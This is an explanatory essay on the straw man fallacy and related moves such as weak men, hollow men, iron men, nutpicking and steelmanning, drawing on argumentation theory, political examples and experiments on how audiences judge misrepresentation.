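# The straw man fallacy and its variants: weak men and hollow men

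## How the classic straw man works and why it counts as a fault

A person who attacks a straw man misrepresents an opposing view and then claims to have answered it. Logic textbooks list the move among the informal fallacies, the faults that lie in how people use an argument and not in its logical form. In the classic version, which the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call the representational form, a critic distorts what a real opponent said and attacks the distortion. (Critics can also pick out a feeble opponent, a "weak man", or invent one, a "hollow man".)

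Aikin and Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) illustrates the representational form with an exchange about academic job interviews. Philo reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend the practically obligatory interview at its Eastern meeting because it is expensive, inconvenient and stressful for everyone involved. Sophia replies that completely abandoning the system is hardly desirable, and that "we ought to reject their suggestions".

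Philo has relayed a proposal to amend, which its supporters justify by citing expense, inconvenience and stress. Sophia responds as if they had proposed to abandon. She finds abandonment undesirable, which may well be true, and concludes that the suggestions should be rejected. That conclusion doesn't follow even if she is right about abandonment, because objections to abandonment don't show that amendment is a bad idea. She also doesn't address the supporters' complaints, so someone who accepts her reply never learns whether they were any good.

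The informal logicians Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair reduced the pattern to three conditions in a 1983 textbook. One arguer attributes position Q to another, the other's position is really R, and the first criticizes Q as though the other held it. Douglas Walton, in *The straw man fallacy* (1996), builds on these conditions and warns students against applying the label to every misquotation. In a straw man, the critic must use the misrepresentation against the person misrepresented. People who cite Einstein's physics as proof that right and wrong are relative to a culture, as some do, misrepresent him to borrow his authority rather than to refute him.

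### Where the name comes from

At the very end of the sixteenth century, a "man of straw" was a dummy, such as a scarecrow. According to Michael Quinion's *Man of straw*, on the site World Wide Words (2008), the phrase soon came to mean a sham argument that a debater sets up to knock down. Quinion rejects a popular story that traces the phrase to bribable witnesses who stood outside courthouses with straw in their shoes, noting that the Oxford English Dictionary does not list a witness for hire among the phrase's senses.

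People complained about the practice before it had a name. Walton finds passages in Aristotle that come close to it, and Palomar College's teaching page *Straw Man* credits the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 with describing the fallacy without naming it. The same page traces the earliest mention of straw in this connection to Isaac Watts's *Logick* of 1725. Watts complained that heated disputers attribute opinions to an opponent that he does not acknowledge, and then triumph over "images of straw of their own making". He treated this as one way of proving something other than the point in dispute. The earliest textbook Walton could find that lists the straw man as a separate fallacy is Stuart Chase's *Guides to Straight Thinking*, from 1956. Walton left open how the fallacy entered the logic curriculum.

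### Two accounts of the fault

Sophia's opinion of abolition may be sound, so it isn't obvious what she did wrong. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that a straw man is not really an error of reasoning. Attributing a view to an opponent who doesn't hold it is a false claim, and refuting a view that nobody asserted is irrelevant. Aikin and Casey (2022), in *Straw Man Arguments*, likewise hold that straw manning has no logical form of its own. Theorists therefore look for the fault in how the two parties deal with each other.

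Walton looks at the position the critic attributes to an opponent. People who argue take on commitments, which are things others can fairly hold them to, given what they said and its context. Walton takes from the logician Charles Hamblin the idea of a running list of commitments, which a speaker adds to by making assertions and other moves. A person's position is the whole list, and it depends on those moves and the kind of conversation, not on what the person privately believes.

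On this account, drawing unpleasant consequences from an opponent's commitments is an ordinary and reasonable way to argue. The critic shows that the opponent's view implies something absurd and validly infers that the view is false. A straw man argument works the same way but starts from a commitment the opponent doesn't have. In Walton's example, Bob takes a moderate green position on industrial pollution. Arlene tells him that people like him are committed to eliminating all private property and all industrial manufacturing, and asks him to imagine the unemployment that would result. Those policies might cause unemployment, but Bob never committed himself to them.

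In pragma-dialectics, the school of the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, a fallacy is a breach of one of the rules for an ideal "critical discussion", in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. Under the third rule, anyone who attacks a standpoint must attack the one the other party actually advanced. A standpoint is the claim a party defends, as distinct from the reasons for it. Steve Oswald and Marcin Lewiński argue in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (2014) that a critic who breaks this rule appears to be testing the opponent's opinion while testing something else, which undermines any chance of settling the dispute reasonably. For example, Philo and Sophia could agree that abolition would be a mistake without discussing amendment at all.

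Walton accepts most of this. He too says that a straw man leaves people arguing at cross purposes and can make a conflict look resolved when it is not. The accounts differ on what a critic has to get right. Suppose Sophia had repeated the proposal correctly but claimed that its supporters were simply afraid of being interviewed, and had rejected it on that ground. For Walton this is a straw man, because a critic must represent the supporters' reasons correctly as well as their conclusion. The pragma-dialectical rule, read literally, covers only the standpoint, which Sophia repeated correctly. A pragma-dialectician can still reach Walton's verdict by treating each reason as a standpoint in its own right once someone has to argue for it, as Oswald and Lewiński do when they analyse a chain of argument.

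Walton also disagrees with van Eemeren and Grootendorst, the founders of pragma-dialectics, about how to classify one example. A speaker dismisses a man's statement by saying that, as a communist, he naturally does not mean it. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call this a straw man of the kind in which a critic refers to the views of the opponent's group. Walton replies that textbooks would normally call it an ad hominem, an attack on the person, because it targets the man's sincerity, though he grants that further details could make it both. Walton's label fits the remark better as it stands, because the speaker refuses to discuss the man's view but has not yet refuted a substitute for it. If the speaker went on to refute communism and claimed to have answered the man, van Eemeren and Grootendorst's label would fit better.

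In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey instead argue that distortion becomes a fallacy when the critic uses it to close the argument too early and to make the opponent look unworthy of a hearing. They describe a music teacher who tells a student that her intonation sounds like a tortured cat. The teacher distorts the student's playing but wrongs nobody, because the exaggeration helps the student hear the problem. This account explains why caricature can be harmless in a lesson, but it is less helpful for Sophia's case, because she is quite polite. Her fault is easier to state in Walton's terms or van Eemeren and Grootendorst's.

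### Testing an accusation

"Amend" plainly does not mean "completely abandon", but most disputed cases involve vaguer words, so both sides can claim to read them correctly. Walton advises starting with the exact words in their context, the thesis the speaker was defending, and any qualifications attached to it. A speaker who is present has special authority over what he thinks now, but he is still bound by his earlier statements. A speaker who is absent should get the benefit of the doubt. When the record is too thin, Walton recommends a conditional verdict, such as "if she meant this, the critic misrepresented her".

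Lewiński and Oswald ask in *When and how do we deal with straw men* (2013) when an observer can justifiably say that a straw man has occurred, and they set out the answer in two stages in a later paper. The observer first works out which readings of the words are plausible in context. A critic who attacks any of those readings has not committed a straw man, even if the speaker dislikes the one chosen. The observer then asks how much charity the setting demands. People working something out together should read each other more generously than declared opponents need to, and some settings call for more precise wording than others.

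Katharina Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, retells an example of Lewiński's that illustrates the first stage. A candidate for an academic job claims to have several books, and an interviewer objects that there is only one. They disagree about whether edited collections count. Both readings of "book" are plausible, so the interviewer has not attacked a straw man by taking the narrow one. It would have been a straw man if the candidate had said at the start that the total included edited collections.

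Oswald and Lewiński apply the test to a debate in the Swiss parliament. In December 2008 Carlo Sommaruga proposed the legal rehabilitation of Swiss citizens who had fought against Franco in the International Brigades. Swiss law forbade service in foreign armies, and most of those prosecuted had gone to prison. Oskar Freysinger, citing George Orwell as a witness, said that the brigades had wanted a Stalinist regime. He then asked whether Sommaruga wanted to rehabilitate people who had fought one totalitarian regime to install another.

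Oswald and Lewiński say that an unkind reading is acceptable between members of rival parties, but that this one was also implausible. They argue that volunteers in the 1930s could not have known what Stalinism would become, and that Freysinger implied Sommaruga endorsed aims he had wrongly attributed to the volunteers. Their claim that Stalin's rule had not yet become totalitarian in the 1930s is shaky, since that decade included the great famine and the Great Terror. Their narrower point, that the volunteers did not know, is easier to defend. The charge against Freysinger is strongest where it concerns Sommaruga, since someone can want to clear the fighters' names without sharing their politics.

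It can be fair to hold someone to an implication they don't welcome. In another of Walton's examples, George complains that postal strikes have made government mail unreliable, and proposes that private companies compete with the Post Office on an equal footing. Bob answers, "But George, you are a communist." If George is an avowed communist who has argued vehemently for years against such an arrangement, and has not withdrawn those arguments, Bob may fairly press the conflict. George then has to drop the old principle, drop the new proposal, or explain why the mail is an exception. He may feel misrepresented, but Bob has used only what George himself has said. If George's communism were instead a mild kind that had always left room for private enterprise in some sectors, there would be no conflict, and Bob would be arguing against a doctrine George never held. Even in the fair version, Bob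 has shown only that George is inconsistent, and private mail might still be a good idea.

Sophia could have made a fair reply of this sort. If the three complaints apply to any interview at a distant conference, they support abolishing the practice as well as amending it, and she could have asked why the reformers stop short of abolition. She would then be presenting abolition as her own inference from their reasons, which Philo could accept or dispute.

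A group's views are harder to check, because there may be no single speaker to quote. The logician Augustus De Morgan described one trap in an 1847 passage that Walton cites. A critic takes one premise from some members of a party and a second premise from others, draws a conclusion from the two, and attributes it to the whole party. Every member may deny that conclusion, some because they reject the first premise and the rest because they reject the second.

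An accusation of straw manning can also be false. Boudry observes that people complain of a straw man when someone challenges a claim they really did make, and that only checking what they said can settle the matter.

### Who is deceived

Philo presumably knows the difference between amending and abandoning, and will not come away believing that anyone had proposed abolition. For this reason, Aikin and Casey hold that critics usually aim a straw man at people who watch the exchange without taking part. Casey adds that it works especially well when the target is not there to respond. The linguist Louis de Saussure, quoted by Stevens, goes further and says the fallacy cannot persuade its target, "since no one can be persuaded that she meant something".

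Oswald and Lewiński suggest an explanation for how onlookers miss the switch. Freysinger said openly that the brigades wanted a Stalinist regime, and his question described them as trying to install a totalitarian one. He didn't state the connecting premise, that Stalinism was totalitarian. His listeners had to supply it to follow his question, and people seldom examine what they have just used to understand a sentence. The question also put Sommaruga on the defensive, which drew attention away from the grounds of the attack.

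Stevens accepts that the typical straw man fools a third party, but argues that it can fool the target too, because people sometimes have reasons they cannot put into words. She imagines Susan, who quits her job in the early 1970s because of sexual harassment, before the term existed. Susan's father depends on her income. She gives him a jumbled account of what happened, and he answers that every workplace has annoying people. Susan has no better description, so she accepts his, concludes that her reasons were poor and asks for her job back.

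Forgetting can have the same effect. In a second example, Finn gives his partner James a careful argument for sending their child to private school. A year later, Finn remembers his conclusion but not his reasoning. James says the argument was only a cover for snobbery, and Finn comes to believe him.

Even a sympathetic listener can misinterpret a speaker. In Stevens's variation, Susan first talks to a kind friend who has never encountered harassment and takes her story to be about awkward romantic attention. Susan trusts her friend and adopts this description, and together they decide that quitting was unjustified.

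These cases are invented, so they show that a target can be fooled but not how often it happens. Finn's case is also less clear than Susan's, because James is attacking a motive as much as an argument. Still, Susan's case is enough to refute Saussure's "no one". Fooling the target also does a different kind of harm. When a straw man fools only the audience, the target still has the original argument and can present it. Susan has lost hers, along with some confidence in her own judgment, and nobody else in the conversation can correct the mistake.

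### Steelmanning and faithful restatement

Writers on argument recommend two remedies that people often confuse. Steelmanning means stating the strongest version of an opposing view before answering it. Faithful restatement means giving a summary that the opponent would accept as accurate, without weakening or improving the view.

One reason to seek out the strongest version of a view is practical. In a 1968 textbook that Walton quotes, T. S. Vernon and L. A. Nissen argue that a doctrine with a large and lasting following must have some merit, and that a critic who cannot state it in its strongest form will underestimate it. The philosopher Trudy Govier warned that interpreters who try to improve an argument beyond what the speaker offered tend to substitute reasons that they themselves find convincing. Stevens points out that the substitute may even be weaker than what the speaker was trying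 to say. Aikin and Casey call a misleading improvement an "iron man".

The best-known advice on the subject comes from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who wanted each side in a debate to state the other's position to the other's satisfaction before replying. The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into a set of rules in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). Critics should first restate the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target wishes to have put it that way. They should then list the points of agreement and mention anything they have learned from the target before criticizing. Dennett asks for fairness, though his rules are sometimes cited as a recipe for steelmanning. Critics may improve the wording but not substitute a better argument that the target would disown, because the target judges the restatement. Under these rules, Sophia would have had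 to say that many people find the Eastern interview costly and stressful and want it changed, and hear Philo agree, before defending it.

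## Weak men, hollow men and iron men

A critic can follow Rapoport's advice and restate an opponent fairly, but still mislead people by choosing the wrong opponent. For example, a critic of libertarianism might accurately report what television pundits say in its favour, refute them, and ignore the theorists who have made the most careful case. The pundits couldn't complain of misquotation, and the objections to them may be sound. But the audience would come away thinking that the critic had answered libertarianism, when he had answered only some of its weakest defenders.

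In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin identified a separate form of the fallacy, which they called the selection form and most writers now call the weak man. The critic represents everyone's words correctly but misrepresents the state of the debate. He even obeys the pragma-dialectical rule about standpoints, at least towards the people he criticizes, because they did advance the view he attacks.

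### Choosing an easy target

A critic can do the same thing to a single opponent by choosing her weakest argument. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Serenity argues that local, seasonal food is preferable to the produce of industrial farms because it doesn't depend on petroleum-intensive fertilizer, doesn't travel across the country, and sustains local farm economies. Archer replies that shorter transport saves very little fuel, and concludes that "Locavorism is loco."

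Archer may well be right about the fuel, but each of Serenity's reasons supports her conclusion independently, and he hasn't answered the other two. If every step of her argument had depended on the fuel savings, his objection would have been enough to defeat it. A listener therefore has to know how an argument's reasons depend on each other before accusing anyone of attacking only its weakest part.

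Archer's omission is easy to notice because Serenity has just stated the reasons he skips. In the libertarianism example, a listener would have to know about books that nobody has mentioned to notice the omission. In *Getting Duped* (Scientific American, 2008), Yvonne Raley and Talisse argue that weak men are harder to detect than distortions for this reason. A distorted view usually resembles the real one, so an alert listener can often guess what the opponent meant, but an accurate report of a bad argument gives the listener no sign that better ones exist.

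Neither critic has to say that his target is the best available, because listeners assume that a speaker has picked an argument worth answering. When Archer discusses one reason and then dismisses the whole movement, they suppose that he has dealt with the strongest reason, since otherwise the dismissal would make no sense. A commenter on *The weak man*, a post on the philosophy blog The Non Sequitur, adds that an audience that thinks the opposition's best argument has already been defeated sees no need to wait for a rejoinder.

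The post compares attacking a straw man to beating up someone else named Mike Tyson, and attacking a weak man to drugging the real Tyson before the fight. The blogger adds that it is fine to defeat a weak argument that someone actually made, unless the critic claims to have defeated a stronger one. Archer could have made his point about fuel fairly by adding that he had not yet considered fertilizer or farm economies.

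Raley and Talisse apply the term "weak man" too broadly in one of their examples. They define using a weak man as selecting an opposing argument or proponent in order to attack it. In their example, from July 2007, the television host Bill O'Reilly blamed the troubles in Iraq on the Iraqi government and its citizens, and left out explanations that might have embarrassed the American administration. That was one-sided, but O'Reilly was endorsing the explanation he had selected, not attacking it.

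### Inventing an opponent

A critic who can't find a weak enough opponent can invent one, which Aikin and Casey call a hollow man. The critic attributes a silly position to some vaguely described group, refutes it, and suggests that the real opposition isn't worth talking to. The usual sign is a phrase such as "some say", which makes it hard to accuse the speaker of lying about anyone in particular.

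Aikin and Casey take their example from a column Peggy Noonan wrote for the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2012, during a controversy over the radio host Rush Limbaugh's remarks. Noonan wrote that "some left-wing men" think their support for abortion rights entitles them to insult women in public life. She then spoke in the voice of such a man, who offers to let women kill their children up to the age of fifteen. Nobody held that view, and Noonan presumably didn't expect readers to think anyone did. Her underlying claim, that some men treat their politics as a licence to be crude, could be true of somebody. But she named no one, so readers can't check the claim and no left-wing man can answer it.

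The phrase "some say" can suggest a hollow man, but it doesn't prove that the opponents are invented. American presidents traditionally don't name their opponents in a State of the Union address, even though those opponents exist. In November 2005 George W. Bush said of the troops in Iraq that "some people say, pull them out right now", and called this a huge mistake. Raley and Talisse classify the remark as a straw man because, they say, not even Bush's most stalwart adversaries wanted an immediate withdrawal. If they are right, it could equally be called a hollow man. But the antiwar activist Cindy Sheehan was demanding exactly that in 2005, so the better charge is that Bush answered real opponents but passed over the larger number who wanted the troops home over several months.

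The idea of an invented opponent had precedents. In 1992, van Eemeren and Grootendorst listed "imputing a fictitious standpoint" to an opponent as one of two forms of straw man, along with distorting a real one. Johnson and Blair's three conditions also allow for it, because they require only that the view attacked differ from the opponent's own. Aikin and Casey added to this by treating the invented opponent as a separate form and pointing out how a speaker can avoid naming the opponent at all.

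The philosopher Mary Leng describes the hollow man differently in a review of Aikin and Casey's 2022 book (Arnon Grunberg excerpts the review in *Norms*). She says the critic ignores the opponent's arguments and claims that they are a smokescreen for terrible motives such as bigotry. Noonan's column does some of this too, since she invents an attitude for her targets as well as an opinion. But the opponent in such a case may be real and named, with only the reasons made up. That makes the move close to an ad hominem, and looking for the phrase "some say" would not help readers spot it.

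### When these moves are fair

Philosophy teachers regularly discuss weak opponents. In *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), Brian Ribeiro asked whether they commit Talisse and Aikin's selection form in their ordinary work. He suggested that they might need to, because an argument may be historically interesting, easy to teach, or simply available. These reasons have little to do with finding the strongest opponent. Aikin and Casey think such choices can be innocent. They point out that logic textbooks also depend on hollow men, because the exercises are full of arguments that few sensible people would make. Students need to see the form of a bad argument, and it doesn't matter whose it is.

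Aikin and Casey also give a case from outside the classroom. Brad says he has heard many arguments against gay marriage in the conservative press. Angelina mentions a particularly bad one, from a blogger who argued that if gay people could marry, nothing would prevent him from marrying his box turtle. Aikin and Casey find no fallacy in her reply because she doesn't suggest that the blogger represents the best of the opposition. They add that bad arguments may have many adherents and take up much of a debate, so refuting them can improve the discussion that follows.

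The writer Julian Sanchez, quoted in the forum post *What are the limits of the weak man*, argues that the weaker argument is sometimes the one most people rely on, because simple arguments spread more easily than good ones. Augustine may have argued better for Christianity than most preachers do, but Sanchez doubts that many people believe because they read Augustine. Commenters on The Non Sequitur disagreed over what this means for John Allen Paulos, a mathematician and popular author who criticized arguments for God's existence, including the cosmological argument, which infers a God from the existence of the universe. One commenter objected that Paulos had not presented the best version of that argument. Another asked why he should, if general readers had mostly met a worse version and found it convincing. Paulos could reasonably answer the worse version, provided he told readers that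 it was not the only one.

Aikin and Casey judge selection and invention as they judge distortion, by whether the critic closes the argument too early and unfairly makes the opponent look incompetent. Archer does both when he calls the whole movement loco, but a critic can do one without the other. Suppose a lecturer presents William Paley's argument that living things, like a watch, must have had a designer. She speaks of Paley with great respect, explains how natural selection answers him, and tells her students that there is nothing to be said for design, without mentioning the modern argument that the constants of physics seem finely tuned for life.

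She has insulted nobody, yet her students now have the same kind of false picture as the audience in the libertarianism example. Closing the argument too early should therefore be enough for a fallacy, even if nobody looks foolish. It is hard to decide what counts as too early, because no teacher can cover everything. But a warning takes much less time than a rebuttal. She could have said in one sentence that there was a newer argument they wouldn't have time for, and left the rest of the lecture as it was.

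### Iron men

Improving someone's argument can distort a debate too. In January 2012 Lesley Stahl of the television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives. She asked how his party's opposition to all tax increases fitted with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor wrongly denied that Reagan had done so, and his spokesperson interrupted to say that Stahl was wrong.

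The blogger Jim Hoft then defended Cantor, accusing Stahl of dishonesty and pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70 percent to 28 percent under Reagan. Hoft had replaced Cantor's claim that Reagan never raised taxes with the much more defensible claim that he cut them overall, which Stahl had never denied. Aikin and Casey call this an iron man. It also made a straw man of Stahl's argument, because anyone who took the new claim for Cantor's position would think that she had missed the point.

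Improving an argument can also change the subject. In another of their examples, Sally complains that members of the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets soldiers' funerals with anti-gay signs, have turned up at her synagogue. She thinks people should ignore them. Priscilla asks whether the church isn't really suggesting that a nation's fate depends on the moral fibre of its people. That idea might be interesting to discuss, but it has very little to do with the signs.

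Aikin and Casey offer four rough criteria for when an iron man is a fallacy. The argument may be unlikely to be relevant or successful even after repair. The repair may take time that people need for discussing more important things. Taking the speaker seriously may encourage more bad arguments. Finally, the improved version may make earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man, as happened to Stahl.

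They use two students to show how much depends on the circumstances. Alfredo objects to John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are, because he doesn't see how they could know what would interest them. His professor credits him with the view that social relations make us who we are, which is more than he meant but shows him how to develop his thought. Bradley responds to Descartes's evil demon with a long story about cough syrup and chickens. His professor could probably extract a philosophical point from it, but the rest of the class would have to wait, and Bradley would learn that he doesn't need to do the reading.

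Only the last of the four criteria directly concerns misrepresentation. The other three are mostly advice about how to use time and attention, and a critic who ignores them may be unwise without misleading anyone. Misrepresentation is also fairly easy to avoid if the person who improves an argument says so. Hoft could have written that Cantor was wrong about the tax increases but that Reagan's cuts were larger, which would have kept his best point and left Stahl's question intact. People who steelman an opponent can take the same precaution. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) conclude more broadly that the difference between good and bad iron manning shows where open-mindedness should stop.

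Whole movements can acquire iron men. *What are the limits of the weak man* borrows the word "sanewashing" from the writer InverseFlorida, who applied it to the slogan "defund the police". InverseFlorida describes people who pick up a position from their social circle without learning the arguments for it. When outsiders show that the usual arguments fail, these people keep the position and insist everyone meant something more reasonable all along. A critic who quotes the original arguments then seems to be picking on a few extremists, even though those arguments may have been common when the slogan spread.

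The forum writer adds that in such a case the complaint of weak-manning is in bad faith. That goes too far, since a person may sincerely hold the reasonable version and deserve an answer to it. That person would still be wrong to tell the critic that nobody had ever meant anything else.

### Nutpicking

When a critic attacks a movement by citing a few of its members, the dispute is usually about how typical those members are. In August 2006 the liberal blogger Kevin Drum was annoyed with conservatives who searched the comment threads of liberal sites for deranged remarks and offered them as evidence about liberals. *Kevin's Law* (2006), in The American Prospect, quotes the rule he proposed, that anyone who has to rely on random blog commenters to show that some bad behaviour is common has "pretty much made exactly the opposite point". He then held a contest to name the practice, and announced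 in the Washington Monthly piece *Nutpicking* that a commenter called BlueMan had won.

Drum called nutpicking both lazy and self-refuting. He reasoned that if a few anonymous commenters are the best evidence available, the behaviour can't be very widespread. The two complaints are in tension, because the second depends on the critic having searched hard. If he has, and found only anonymous commenters, he has some reason to think that the behaviour is rare. A lazy critic stops at the first foolish comment, so he hasn't shown that the behaviour is common, but his poor evidence is little guide to what a proper search would find.

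The American Prospect's writer also argued that on sites where anyone could post a diary, a diary was no better evidence than a comment, but that critics could fairly cite a post that the site's editors had promoted to the front page. People soon applied the word "nutpicking" offline as well. Barry Popik's *Nutpicking (nut + nitpicking/cherry-picking)* collects early uses, including a 2010 article by the journalist David Weigel about the conservative Tea Party movement. Weigel wrote that a cameraman at a protest will focus on the craziest sign. He didn't deny that the movement contained racists, but said that activists usually tried to root them out.

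The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2015), argues that a critic may attack a foolish position if some adherents of a viewpoint hold it, and is unfair only if he claims that it is more widespread than it is. Judging an accusation of straw manning therefore requires comparing how common the critic says the position is with how common surveys show it to be. Caplan, himself a libertarian, has often heard libertarians argue that the drug war is a failure because there are still drugs. He considers this argument foolish, but doesn't feel entitled to protest when critics attribute it to libertarians in general. He thinks people most often commit the fallacy when they assume that the best defenders of a view are scarcely better than its ordinary supporters.

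One of Caplan's readers objected that attacking the most untenable positions does not debunk a philosophy, even if most of its adherents hold them. Caplan and the reader are both right, but about different questions. *What are the limits of the weak man* gives the example of evolution. Many people who accept it may believe that animals evolve within their own lifetimes. A survey could establish how many do, and the result might be a good reason to improve biology lessons, but it would not be a reason to doubt evolution.

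Caplan's test suits a case that Raley and Talisse describe. In 2005 the conservative activist David Horowitz attacked the radical views of Ward Churchill, a professor of ethnic studies, and wrote that they represented those of a "substantial segment" of academics. Raley and Talisse object that he ignored more mainstream and more highly regarded scholars. But the existence of such scholars doesn't refute him, because a substantial segment need not be a majority. His claim was about how many academics held such views, and one professor was far too little evidence for it.

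### Why moderates defend extremists

Nutpicking is more than a minor nuisance because moderates often don't disown the people a critic has picked. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains why in *Weak Men Are Superweapons*, on Slate Star Codex (2014). He starts with an argument on the social network Tumblr. A woman he calls Alice wrote that she hated people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. Beth, who had diagnosed herself after a lot of careful research, took offence. Alexander asks why, since she wasn't the kind of person Alice had described.

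His answer begins with the idea that people see some members of a category as more typical than others, as a sparrow seems a more typical bird than an ostrich. An American who thinks of religion probably pictures a local church. If atheists keep talking about Westboro, people may start to picture its leader Fred Phelps instead, even if no one says he is typical. A religious speaker would then have to begin by explaining that she doesn't picket funerals.

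Alexander then argues that people who have watched somebody demolish a terrible argument for an idea are more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they meet a much better argument for it. He calls this inoculation and suspects that it explains why atheists spend so much time on creationism. If he is right, attacking creationists hurts Christians who have never believed in creationism. Experimenters can test whether inoculation happens, but Alexander supports the claim here only with examples.

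Alexander's last step concerns self-protection. He imagines a Jew in czarist Russia who hears a true report that a Jewish man has killed a Christian child. The next day a priest preaches on the death of Christ, and after that people complain about Jewish bankers. Each remark makes the listener uncomfortable but seems too limited to protest about. Then a neighbour who owes him money refuses to pay, and warns him that everyone would side with a Christian against a Jew. None of the earlier remarks was about him, but together they have left him without allies. Someone who sees this coming has a motive to defend other members of his group early, including some he dislikes. Alexander thinks that Beth defended careless self-diagnosers because she expected to be treated the same way they were.

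This last step needs less evidence than the one before it, because moderates will close ranks if they fear that an attack will spread to them, whether or not audiences really become resistant. Closing ranks may still be a bad strategy, since a religious moderate who defends Westboro may strengthen the association she is worried about. One of Alexander's readers suggested that moderates should instead say what they are doing about the extremists, but admitted never having seen anyone try it.

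Alexander's examples also go beyond the fallacy that Talisse and Aikin described. A critic who commits that fallacy implies that the weak opponent is the best available, but some of Alexander's speakers say explicitly that they mean only the fanatics or the criminals. The harm comes from many such remarks together, so it may be impossible to show that any one speaker has made a bad argument. Moderates may still have good reason to worry about the pattern.

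Alexander sees that this could be used to silence people with genuine grievances. He imagines an atheist whom members of Westboro harass by throwing bricks through his window and picketing his friends' funerals. When the atheist asks for help, other religious people tell him to stop talking about the church because he is making them look bad. He replies that he isn't very interested in religion and just wants the bricks to stop. Alexander holds that victims of an unrepresentative few have a right to complain, even though their complaints will unfairly damage the rest of the group, and he offers no rule for reconciling the two interests. The atheist has not used a weak man in Talisse and Aikin's sense, because he draws no conclusion about religion. If he argued that the harassment showed Christianity to be false, the other religious people could fairly object to the argument, but he would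 still be entitled to their help in stopping the harassment.

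## What experiments show about straw men and misjudged opponents

Aikin and Casey hold that critics usually aim straw men at onlookers, and experimenters have mostly tested them on onlookers too. Participants read an exchange between two people and judge it. The researchers vary how the second speaker describes the first. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, Younis (2026) reports three such experiments, each with 200 participants and preregistered predictions.

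### What misrepresentation costs a speaker

Younis's participants read six dialogues about where to give money. In one, the choice was between a charity with low overheads and a charity with high overheads that achieved more per dollar. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity, and Speaker B gave an argument for the other. B's argument was the same in every version, but before giving it, B restated A's case accurately, misrepresented it in the same number of words, or didn't mention it. Each participant saw all three treatments, but never two versions of the same dialogue.

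In the first experiment, participants rated B's trustworthiness on six seven-point scales, such as "dishonest" to "honest" and "biased" to "unbiased". B scored 0.39 points lower after misrepresenting A than after restating A accurately, and 0.35 points lower than after leaving A's case out. In the second experiment, participants rated how reasonable B's response was, and the gaps were larger, at 0.74 and 0.67 points. In the third, however, misrepresentation made no significant difference to whether participants found B's arguments persuasive or which charity they would choose for a $1,000 donation.

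Younis suggests that participants judged how B treated A separately from how good B's own argument was, which is plausible because B's argument never changed. But the experiment could have missed a small effect. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between misrepresenting A and ignoring A was 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.12, so a true gain or loss of 0.2 points would fit the data.

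Accurate restatement did no better than silence on any measure, but the experiments were a weak test of Rapoport's and Dennett's advice. Before the main experiments, 81 other people rated how accurately B represented A. On a seven-point scale on which 4 meant "undecided", the faithful versions averaged 4.88 and the distorted ones 2.54. Readers found even the faithful versions only fairly accurate, well short of Dennett's standard. B also never answered the arguments after restating them. Younis notes that, in earlier persuasion research, speakers who raised opposing arguments and refuted them were more credible and persuasive than speakers who ignored them, while on most topics speakers who only mentioned them gained nothing. Finally, Rapoport expected restatement to help mainly by making the opponent feel understood and therefore listen better, but Younis's participants were all bystanders.

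B's failure to answer A also limits the finding about misrepresentation. According to Walton, a critic commits a straw man by using a distortion to refute someone. B distorted A's case and then moved on to a separate argument, so Younis measured the effect of the distortion without the refutation. An audience that watches B refute the distorted view might be more impressed with B, or more resentful.

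The setting was also unusually calm. Younis chose charity dilemmas partly because earlier research had found that people change their minds about them when they get new information. People arguing about abortion or immigration may more readily forgive a distortion that helps their own side.

### When a distortion gets past the audience

Younis didn't ask participants in the main experiments whether they had noticed the distortion, because the question might have alerted them to it. These experiments therefore don't test Oswald and Lewiński's theory that fallacies persuade because people fail to recognise them. The theory builds on the work of the communication scholar Sally Jackson, who proposed that people accept most of what they hear by default and stop checking once it takes more effort than the issue seems worth. If so, straw men should work best on people who don't much care about the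 issue.

Bizer, Kozak and Holterman found some evidence for this in 2009. Their participants read statements from two fictitious candidates and said which they preferred. One candidate's statement included a straw man in some versions but not in others. Some participants were told that the election was in their own state, and others that it was in a distant one. According to Younis, the straw man made no difference across the whole sample. It helped the candidate who used it when the election was in a distant state, but had no effect when it was in the participants' own state. It also worked better on people who like to form an opinion quickly than on people who don't.

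The researchers had built the difference in relevance into the design, and the personality result points the same way, so this effect is less likely to be a fluke than most that appear in only part of a sample. It is harder to say what it predicts for Younis's participants. They had no personal stake in the charities, which should have made them easy to fool, but having to rate every dialogue probably made them read more carefully than someone half-listening to a candidate from another state.

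A critic's wording also matters. *What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) reports three experiments in French. In the first, readers found a straw man more acceptable when it distorted a speaker's argument than when it distorted the standpoint. Distorting a reason may seem less serious because someone can reject one reason and still share the conclusion. The result is awkward for a literal reading of the pragma-dialectical rule, because readers were more tolerant of distorted arguments, which the rule leaves out.

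The second experiment concerned the French connective *puisque* (roughly "since"), which signals that the speaker is relying on something another person has said. Readers found a straw man less acceptable when *puisque* introduced the distorted content than when the critic placed that content next to the rest of the reply without a connective. The word may have prompted them to check whether the other person had said what the critic claimed.

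The third experiment compared distortions of what a speaker said with distortions of what the speaker implied. Suppose someone says that having a child brings a lot of financial charges. A critic can distort the words by exaggerating one phrase and talking of "financial ruin", or distort the implication by replying as if the speaker had said it was only about the money. Readers accepted distortions of the words more easily, perhaps because the familiar wording made the reply look like a fair report.

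When readers gave a reply low marks, Schumann and colleagues inferred that they had sensed a distortion. This evidence is indirect, because a reader could dislike a reply for being rude or silly without comparing it with the original. In *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, Schumann (2022) found that readers easily notice that a person who uses a straw man disagrees with the target, whether they are asked about agreement or disagreement. But readers could notice the disagreement without realizing that one person had misreported the other.

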